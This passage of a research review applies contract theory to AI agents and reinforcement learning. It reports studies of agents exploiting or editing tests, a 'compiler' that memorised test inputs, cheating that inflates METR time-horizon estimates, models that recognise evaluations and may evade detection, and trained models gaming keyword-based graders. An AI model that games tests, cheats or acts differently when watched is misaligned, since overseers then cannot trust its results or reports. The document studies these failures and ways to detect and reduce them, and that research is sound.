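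The benchmarks define and detect exploitation differently, so their rates are not directly comparable, but they fit the idea that agents weigh the shortcut against the honest alternative. Exploitation is common where honest work cannot pass or cannot match the shortcut's score, and rarer where an honest solution is achievable. Thaman found that models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited harder versions more often. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, the rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data makes honest prediction easier. The exception was the task with repeated users or devices, where looking up the answer remained the easiest way to get a high score.

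A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also arise without the agent gaming the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

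Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking. At least one agent clearly exploited the tests, by submitting a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tried to combine the features and failed would produce the same kind of gap. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if many failures reflect limited ability. The gap is therefore a better measure of how far visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents cheat.

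### A score that depends on how cheating is counted

When exploitation is common, how evaluators treat suspect results can affect a score more than sampling noise does. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

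| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, so a principal that rewarded this score would be paying mainly according to how it chose to count cheating. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

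### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the agent behaves differently during it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open-weight models from four families and found that all six represent this distinction internally in at least some layers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models. Signs of awareness remained after the researchers rewrote the prompts, and altering the models' internal activations could strengthen or weaken those signs.

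A model that internally distinguishes tests from real work doesn't necessarily act on that distinction. A buyer needs to know how much the model's behaviour differs between tested and untested work, and awareness is only a sign that it may differ. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

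If behaviour does differ between tested and untested tasks, incentives can be severely weakened. Suppose a buyer runs evaluator B on one task in ten and pays $25 for a pass, the smallest bonus that makes the good model worthwhile when the provider cannot tell which tasks are tested. If the provider's system could recognise every tested task, the provider would run the good model only on those. It would then earn an average of $1.65 per task, compared with $0.75 if it used the good model on every task. A larger bonus would not help, because it would never apply to the untested tasks.

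Incentives can still work when the system recognises some of the tests, but they cost more. Suppose it recognises half of the tested tasks and mistakes one ordinary task in ten for a test. A task it does not take for a test then has a 5.8% chance of counting, and the bonus has to rise to $43 to make using the good model on it worthwhile. The buyer's average payment rises from $1.75 to about $3. A buyer can therefore save money by drawing its test tasks from real requests, so that they look like the provider's other tasks.

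An agent may influence how much of its misbehaviour is detected. METR saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and it finds the model's open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could reflect better conduct or weaker detection, and METR says telling them apart would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

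### What reduces exploitation?

In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests had the largest effect, reducing successful exploitation to almost zero. It also lowered the models' scores on the original, honest tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to guide their work. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores and worked well for models that cheated mainly by editing tests, but other forms of exploitation continued.

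The table shows the measured effect of other countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Experiment | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, GPT-5, short problems | Zhong and colleagues | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, GPT-5, software repairs | Zhong and colleagues | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues | 54% | 9% |
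| Rule against invalid shortcuts, seven agents | Prasad and colleagues | 60% | 54% |
| Simple hardening of the test environment | Thaman | About 6.5% | About 0.8% |

Instructions are an unreliable remedy. The rule that Prasad and colleagues tested cut GPT-5.4's rate by 24 points but made no significant difference for four of the seven agents. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not help either. Changes to the task or the environment worked better, and the hardening that Thaman tested did not reduce task success. Letting agents stop and report a fault helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with GPT-5. The contract would also have to reward such reports, since a provider paid only for passes earns nothing for honestly reporting that a task is impossible.

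Hardening can work in the running example even if tuned output still passes A 90% of the time. If hardening raised the cost of tuning from $0.20 to $1.50 per task, the old $5 bonus would again make the good model the provider's best choice.

A monitor can also restore the incentive. Suppose it examines work that passes A and cancels the payment when it detects tuning. If it never flags honest work, it has to catch only 29% of tuned passes for the $5 bonus to work again. Zhong and colleagues found that model-based monitors detected 86–89% of exploits on short problems and 42–65% on software repairs, so even the lowest of these rates would be enough. False alarms would raise the cost, and the calculation assumes that the provider does not learn which kinds of tuning the monitor misses.

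Catching exploits is easier when the evaluator knows where to look. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts in 89 coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. For benchmarks without planted shortcuts, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) proposes a cycle in which model judges look for passes that an agent did not earn, maintainers fix the flaw that allowed them, and the agent attempts the task again. The cycle has to continue because the set of actions available to agents grows as they improve, so a flaw that was harmless when the benchmark was new may become exploitable.

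Held-out tests also become less informative when they are reused. Prasad and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an entrant can climb a public leaderboard by repeatedly querying the same hidden test set, because each score reveals a little about the answers. A buyer that paid a provider every month on the same B tasks would run this risk. If repeated feedback raised tuned work's pass rate on B from 30% to 50%, the buyer's average payment would rise from $1.75 to $2.80 per task, so the buyer could justify spending up to $1.05 per task on fresh tests to prevent that.

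## Does the theory hold for a model trained on the signal?

A provider can use repeated feedback from a test to tune its work. In reinforcement learning, developers use the same kind of feedback to train models. Here the developer is the principal, and the model in training is the agent.

Much of contract theory does not apply to a model trained on the signal, though it still matters how well the signal separates good work from bad. The model signs no contract and cannot refuse the work, so the developer does not have to match an outside offer or compensate it for risk. Rewards are numbers that cost the developer nothing, so there is no agency rent, and they can be negative, so limited liability does not apply. A provider also picks the most profitable of all the actions open to it, whereas training can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces some of the time.

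### Random errors slow learning

Suppose a grader accepts correct answers with probability TP and wrong answers with probability FP, whatever else the answers contain. If the model is correct with probability a, its expected reward is

TP·a + FP·(1 − a) = FP + (TP − FP)·a

Raising accuracy, a, by one point raises the expected reward by TP − FP points. As long as TP exceeds FP, the adjustment that raises expected reward fastest also raises accuracy fastest. Errors of this kind therefore only scale the strength of learning by TP − FP, which also sets the bonus in a pay contract. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation.

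A buyer makes up for a small gap with a larger bonus, but a developer needs more samples. Suppose evaluators A, B and C grade single answers, accepting correct ones at the good model's pass rates and wrong ones at the cheap model's. If a change in behaviour would raise the model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, the earlier approximation gives the number of answers needed to detect the improvement:

| Grader | TP − FP | Answers needed, before and after the change |
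|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 385 each |
| B | 0.40 | 2,400 each |
| C | 0.25 | 3,800 each |
| A | 0.20 | 8,100 each |

Training involves no significance tests, but like them it relies on averaging to separate the signal from the noise. The ranking depends on σ²/m², which also determined how much a risk-averse agent had to be paid. C had the lowest expected payment when payments could not be negative, but it has no such advantage in training.

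### What normalisation changes

Many developers normalise rewards before using them. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, the model answers each question several times. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap between correct and wrong answers becomes

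(TP − FP)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the grader's verdicts. At 50% accuracy, this is 2 for a perfect grader, 0.80 for B, 0.66 for C and 0.44 for A.

Doubling every reward now has no effect, so the developer has no equivalent of a larger bonus. The usual correction for a grader's errors, which subtracts FP from each reward and divides by TP − FP, also has no effect if it is applied before normalisation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections directly to the updates. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same verdict, so a test that is far too easy or far too hard is useless for training.

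Rad and colleagues tested their theory by flipping verdicts at random while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| TP − FP | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
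| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when the gap was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost nearly all of its ability when it was slightly negative. Rad and colleagues argue that noise affects the rate of learning but not its "fate", meaning that any positive gap eventually leads to the same accuracy. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when accuracies were still well apart, so the experiment supports the claim about the direction of learning better than the claim about final accuracy.

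Of the two graders with a gap of 0.3, the one that accepted wrong work did worse. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for the last stage of learning, but those formulas predict faster progress with that grader, which never rejects correct work. The ratio (TP − FP)/σ explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, it is about 2.3 times as large for the grader that never accepts wrong work, because that grader's verdicts vary less.

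Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This penalty works like a cost of effort, because training settles where further gains in reward no longer outweigh the added penalty. With the penalty, a smaller gap slows training and also lowers the model's final accuracy, though the developer can offset this by weakening the penalty.

Models also differ in how much random noise they tolerate, in ways that TP − FP does not predict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although TP − FP was still 0.4.

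### Errors that a model can learn to produce

The derivation fails if a grader's errors depend on what else an answer contains. Suppose a grader makes only one kind of mistake, which is to accept any wrong answer that includes a certain phrase. The expected reward is then

P(correct) + P(wrong and includes the phrase)

Training increases the sum, and the second term can grow at the expense of the first.

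Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a grader for sums of long decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with an accurate grader. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. A grader that rejected every correct answer written in English had the same effect. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

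Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly everything by about step 50, and learning stalled at a middling accuracy. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and opened with the word, but their accuracy also levelled off too early. When the keyword was "python", they learned to write code that they could not run and then make up its result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

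The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Behaviour that went with wrong answers led to collapse if it was common at the start, but usually disappeared if it was rare. The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

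A paid provider can use an exploit as soon as it knows about one, but a model in training has to produce it by chance before the grader can reward it. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which weak tests accepted some wrong programs, but their share did not grow over 800 steps and accuracy on separate tests was unaffected. In another study, five of ten training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly because the model started giving empty answers, which the judge accepted.

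A developer with an accurate but expensive grader can use it on only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate grader every tenth step largely fixed the early levelling-off, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. A buyer who inspects work less often can compensate by paying more when an inspection finds good work. If rewards are normalised, raising them would not help the developer, who would instead have to make larger updates on the accurately graded steps.

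### Can random rewards improve a model?

A grader that ignores correctness has TP = FP, so the model should learn nothing from it. But Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that other model families improved little or got worse.

One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations that the model could not have memorised. Accurate rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026)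 similarly proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers.

Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, a limit on the size of each update, which they thought favoured habits the model already had. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on meaningless text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with a standard mathematics instruction, which suggests that the instruction drew out existing abilities.

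Improvement during training does not prove that the grader was informative. A developer could do a control run with random rewards to help show how much of the improvement came from the grader.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

For qualities such as helpfulness, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Benchmarks usually rate reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy alone does not make a reward model effective for training. A reward model that scores good answers 0.51 and bad ones 0.49 ranks every pair correctly, but it gives the training algorithm only a weak signal.

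They measure this with reward variance, the variance of scores across the answers a model is likely to give to the same question. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models scaled to the same range. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, provided the "true" reward. The table shows four of the signals they used.

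| Training signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model trained on other answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with its differences compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training questions), training on one imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the signals tested, the improvement in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. Averaging reward variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

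Noise also makes scores vary, so high reward variance does not guarantee a useful signal. A grader that flips a coin has high reward variance but gives the model nothing to learn from. The developer wants variation that reflects real differences in quality. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model produced the largest rise in the scores that reward model assigned, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the best models. Compression would also matter less under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences. The main experiment used a method that only subtracts an average.

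The best reward model also depends on which model is being trained. Different models give different answers, and a reward model may separate one model's answers well and another's poorly. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with public reward models and several language models. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every model a developer might train.

### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the result of training?

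Reward models' benchmark scores predict training results poorly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The models trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of these was trained with the reward model that had the lowest benchmark score. The correlation is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight reward models. The trained models also scored so similarly that there was little difference to predict.

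Some newer benchmarks are designed to predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with training results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives, but these values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons for their verdicts. Accuracy alone predicted training results weakly, but a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with them on one dataset. A reward model that reaches correct verdicts for bad reasons on a benchmark may misjudge the unfamiliar answers that training produces.

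Accuracy matters more when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several finished answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose, because the choice depends only on how the model ranks the answers.

### Too much optimisation

Even a useful reward model can become harmful if training continues for too long. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training raised the score from a second, imperfect reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, the gain in gold score follows

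R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is gone by d = e^(α/β). A model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point therefore loses everything it gained.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

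More recent work suggests that graders can get worse as the model changes. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, an AI checker's chance of rejecting a wrong answer fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger, though this was measured outside training. In another, a weak judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. But judges working without the list still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts, so better grading had not fixed the list's lack of congruity with answer quality.

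### Rewards for final answers and rewards for steps

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward also scores the steps that led to it. A correct answer may rest on faulty reasoning, so the informativeness principle offers one reason to use step scores. When an agent can shape every measure of its work, a buyer that can pay for the outcome directly has no use for other measures. Step scores can still help a training algorithm, which has to work out which of many steps made the answer right and gets little information about that from a single score at the end. Setlur and colleagues, cited in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), found that rewarding progress at each step gave 8% higher accuracy than outcome rewards and was 5 to 6 times as efficient.

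Sources disagree about whether step rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls them harder to game, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them easier to game if the designer specifies them badly. Both can be true, because step scores make it harder to earn reward through a lucky guess but usually come from another model that makes errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 43% of the gain in step scores disappeared after researchers reworded the answers, which means much of the improvement was in style. In another experiment, using a step-scoring model as the only source of reward cut a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71% to 31%.

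How the developer combines the step scores makes a large difference. If the reward is their sum, ten mediocre steps scoring 0.6 each give a reward of 6, while three perfect steps give 3, so the model gains by padding. If the reward is the lowest score instead, the ten mediocre steps give 0.6 and the three perfect steps give 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that this change substantially reduces exploitation.

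Another method, potential-based shaping, rewards each step by how much it raises an estimate Φ of the solution's progress:

Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

These rewards add up to the last value of Φ minus the first, because the values in between cancel. If Φ always ends at zero, every answer to a question gets the same total from its steps, and the best strategy is still to get the final answer right. The step rewards therefore help only if the algorithm assigns credit to each step separately. Developers can complete a partial solution several times and count how often it leads to a correct answer, instead of training a model to score steps. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) uses this approach, which requires extra computation.

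A developer can also restrict when step scores count. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the program passes its tests, so plausible reasoning that leads to a broken program gets no reward. Gupta and Joshi describe the opposite rule, which uses step scores only when every attempt at a question fails and a normalised outcome reward therefore gives no signal. This rule avoided the exploitation that occurred when step scores were the whole reward.

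## Do providers and deployed agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

A contract works only if the agent responds to it, whereas a training algorithm changes a model's behaviour whether or not the model has any interest in the reward. Contract theory derives the agent's response by assuming that the agent bears the cost of its effort, knows the contract and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. It also assumes that the principal keeps its promise to pay and knows how likely each result is under each action.

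A company that serves AI models meets the first two assumptions, because it pays for the computation and has usually written the terms of sale itself. A signed contract also commits the client to pay, although a client that can leave at any time has not committed to buying for any set period. This leaves open whether providers cut hidden effort when doing so is profitable, and whether clients know enough about the signal to notice.

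A deployed language model fits the assumptions less well. It pays no computing bills, and it has information about a contract only if its prompt describes the contract. A user who promises it a tip has no way to pay one. It may still behave as if it had costs and earnings, but that needs testing.

### Can a client tell which model ran?

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect a secret model substitution. They created the substitutions themselves, mostly by quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run.

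| Method | Result | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | About 50% accuracy between a model and its quantized version, the same as guessing | Use a quantized version |
| Ask the model what it is | Models named their family, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time | Add a hidden instruction to give another name |
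| Compare many answers with those of a reference copy | No better than chance when 20% of answers came from a quantized version | Substitute on only some requests |
| Run a benchmark | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and its quantized version 77.8% | Recognise the questions and run the genuine model on them |
| Compare the probabilities of individual tokens | Sensitive even to quantization | Stop disclosing the probabilities |

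Classifiers do much better when the substitute is a different model. Earlier research had reached about 98% accuracy between unrelated models and about 80% between sizes of the same one. The most reliable check that Cai and colleagues describe is special hardware that certifies which model it is running. In their test, the hardware cut tokens per second by 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once and by 15% when it handled one. But the provider has to install it, and a provider that substitutes models has little reason to.

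All of these comparisons are complicated by the fact that even an honest provider's outputs can differ from those of a client's own copy of the model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with the models set to always choose the most likely next token. The outputs never matched exactly, because hardware and software differ. Providers also set temperatures, penalise repetition and add their own instructions, usually without telling customers. A client that knows only how a model behaves on the client's own computer therefore doesn't know what distribution of the signal to expect from an honest provider.

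*API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit designed for this problem. The auditor needs a copy of the promised model, which it uses to score each answer from the service. For each token it compares the surprisal s, which is higher for less likely tokens, with the average surprisal H that the model's own choices would have at that point. The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(s − H)/√(Σσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that remain unusual. The auditor therefore picks the single temperature that brings the total of the scores closest to zero, and then counts the answers with z above 3. It flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold, set so that the promised model would exceed it at most 5% of the time under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

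The audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on the 26 services that the researchers classed as honest. With 200 requests and a substitute model answering one in ten, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of two older tests detected no substitutions in the main comparisons once they had to tolerate the same honest variation. One test, studied by Cai and colleagues, compares a service with a reference copy. The other came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which aimed to catch providers that recognise unusual queries and send them to the genuine model.

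The audit caught an older Qwen model from one supplier standing in for the newest one 69% of the time under ordinary user settings. It never caught the same older model when it came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. The audit also requires the model's parameters, so nobody outside the company that owns a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra can use it on that model.

This uncertainty makes a contract more expensive. Suppose the good model's pass rate on evaluator B could be anywhere from 62% to 70%, depending on how an honest provider serves it. The bonus then has to be large enough for a pass rate of 62%, so it rises from $2.50 to $1/(0.62 − 0.30) = $3.13.

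### Do providers substitute models?

The clearest evidence comes from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known commercial models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) queried these services and compared their answers with a database of known models. Of the endpoints (the addresses that serve a particular model), 45.83% failed the identity check and another 12.50% deviated substantially from the official model. These percentages fit 11 and 3 endpoints out of 24, so the sample may be small. Two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, which are cheaper open models.

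The behavior of unofficial resellers is weak evidence of how established providers behave, because resellers have less reputation to lose and their customers may have little recourse. Most of the detection experiments used substitutions that researchers constructed, so they measure what an audit would catch but not how often providers cheat.

A failed audit also doesn't show what the provider intended. *API-TAIL* reports that a model developer's own service passed only because the list of honest configurations included repetition penalties. Without those configurations, the audit would have indicated that the developer was not serving its own model. Even a real substitution may not be an attempt to save money. Cai and colleagues mention load balancing, in which a busy provider sends requests to a less heavily used variant, though the customer still does not get what it paid for.

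Even a low false-alarm rate can mislead a client that audits many services. Suppose one service in twenty substitutes models, and the audit always detects this but also falsely flags 6.9% of honest services. About 57% of the flagged services would then be honest. A second audit with fresh prompts would reduce that to about 8%, so it is well worth running before accusing anyone. For *API-TAIL*, 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and take a few minutes of computing.

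Evidence of intent would have to come from other sources, such as internal routing rules. Load balancing would also be an unlikely explanation if a provider served the genuine model on well-known benchmark questions and a cheaper one on everything else. A mismatch between model families is more suspicious than a small shift in style, though a reseller might have bought access from a dishonest supplier.

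Audits for model substitution check only one hidden choice, which model the provider runs. Such an audit would probably have found nothing wrong when Claude Code's work deteriorated after a change to its effort settings. That change could save the provider money, but its stated aims were to use fewer tokens and respond faster, and some customers want both.

The audits support the assumption that some providers will cut quality when customers pay a flat price and cannot see the difference. They don't test the theory's prediction that the same providers would stop if their pay depended on results. Testing that would require observing providers under more than one contract.

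### Models that face explicit payoffs

Researchers can vary the contract much more easily when the agent is a language model. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a model can either answer its own question and earn 0.35 or find out, at a cost of k, which of a teammate's options is unsafe. In this version, finding out guarantees that the team succeeds. Team success is worth 1 in total, and the model receives a share α of it. The model gains from finding out only if α − k is more than 0.35, but the team gains whenever 1 − k is.

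Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine values of k and many values of α. Three models switched at close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. The table shows how often each paid for the information when doing so would earn it slightly less than, the same as, or slightly more than its own question.

| Model | 0.05 less | Equal | 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
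| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, paid for the information more than half the time at every combination of cost and share. Fable paid in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised keeping the teammate from an unsafe choice. Opus paid in 46.3% of all decisions where paying left it worse off, compared with 15% of those where the loss was only 0.05. It must therefore have helped more often when the loss was larger, the opposite of what one would expect from a payoff-maximiser that makes occasional mistakes.

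A model's behaviour also depended on the form of the game. When Fable played the whole game with a partner whose behaviour was not fixed in advance, it acquired information 56% of the time when the information was free and only 6% of the time when it cost 0.15, although both players would have gained from paying up to 0.30. Because the same model looks generous in one version and frugal in the other, a buyer could not predict its conduct elsewhere by assigning it a fixed degree of selfishness.

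These experiments show that some models can precisely follow an incentive when the prompt states it as a payoff. But the options in these games only deduct points, so a model saves no computation by choosing the one with the smaller deduction. Working out which option earns more points is also part of the task. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would skip a tedious check in real work because nobody was paying for it.

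### Promises, threats and encouragement

A promised reward for good work is closer to a real contract, because the model has to decide how well to do a task it would do anyway. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough to predict 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

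Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered. If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, their entries for those outcomes should have won more often.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
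| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes had no detectable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a direct appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them. This shows that the models could do better than they did by default and that the judges could detect the improvement. Some of the gain may come from length, since the appeal added about 66 words to an incident report and the judges tended to prefer longer reports. The models did worse work for harmful causes, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, which suggests that the stakes can affect quality when they involve something developers train models to avoid.

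Promising money to the model itself has had little effect in the larger tests. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a grid. Neither promising payment for correct answers nor telling the models to act like human participants changed their performance significantly. The test had limited room to find an effect, though, because average accuracy was already at least 90% on four of the tasks, and the researchers had set reasoning effort to "high" wherever a model allowed it. On the hardest tasks, such as Sudoku, a model may fail however hard it tries.

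Tone seems to matter just as little. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-4o, now an old model, the same 570 questions ten times in each of several tones. The model answered 88.72% correctly when threatened and 88.47% when addressed very politely, a difference of about one question in 570. Repeated runs in the polite tone varied more than that, by up to 2.1 percentage points.

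The results in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) are more mixed. Encouraging prompts helped some models and not others, and they affected effort more than the quality of the result. For every model except Llama 3, threatening to take money away worked better than offering it. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced both effort and performance. A buyer could therefore more easily worsen a model's work through careless wording than improve it by promising a reward.

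*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) helps explain the pattern by distinguishing incentives that changed how the task was scored, for example by subtracting an expected penalty, from those that only restated an objective the agent already had. The restatements had small effects, with slopes of 0.010 to 0.079, and the paper concludes that stating an incentive in a prompt is not enough to bind an agent to it. A penalty in the scoring rule changes which action is correct, as the payoffs do in the game with teammates, while a promised tip only gives the model something extra to care about without changing the correct action.

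### Measuring how strongly an agent responds

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes measuring an agent's response by its incentive elasticity, the percentage change in the principal's return divided by the percentage change in a lever such as a bonus or a budget. The return is the value of successful work divided by the cost of the resources used. To estimate this elasticity, the principal changes one lever on randomly chosen tasks and leaves the others unchanged.

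In Su's simulation, cutting the bonus rate by a third lowered the return by 1.5%, an elasticity of about 0.04 that was indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the agent's permissions from an average level of 3.6 to 1 lowered the return by 74.6%, an elasticity of 1.03.

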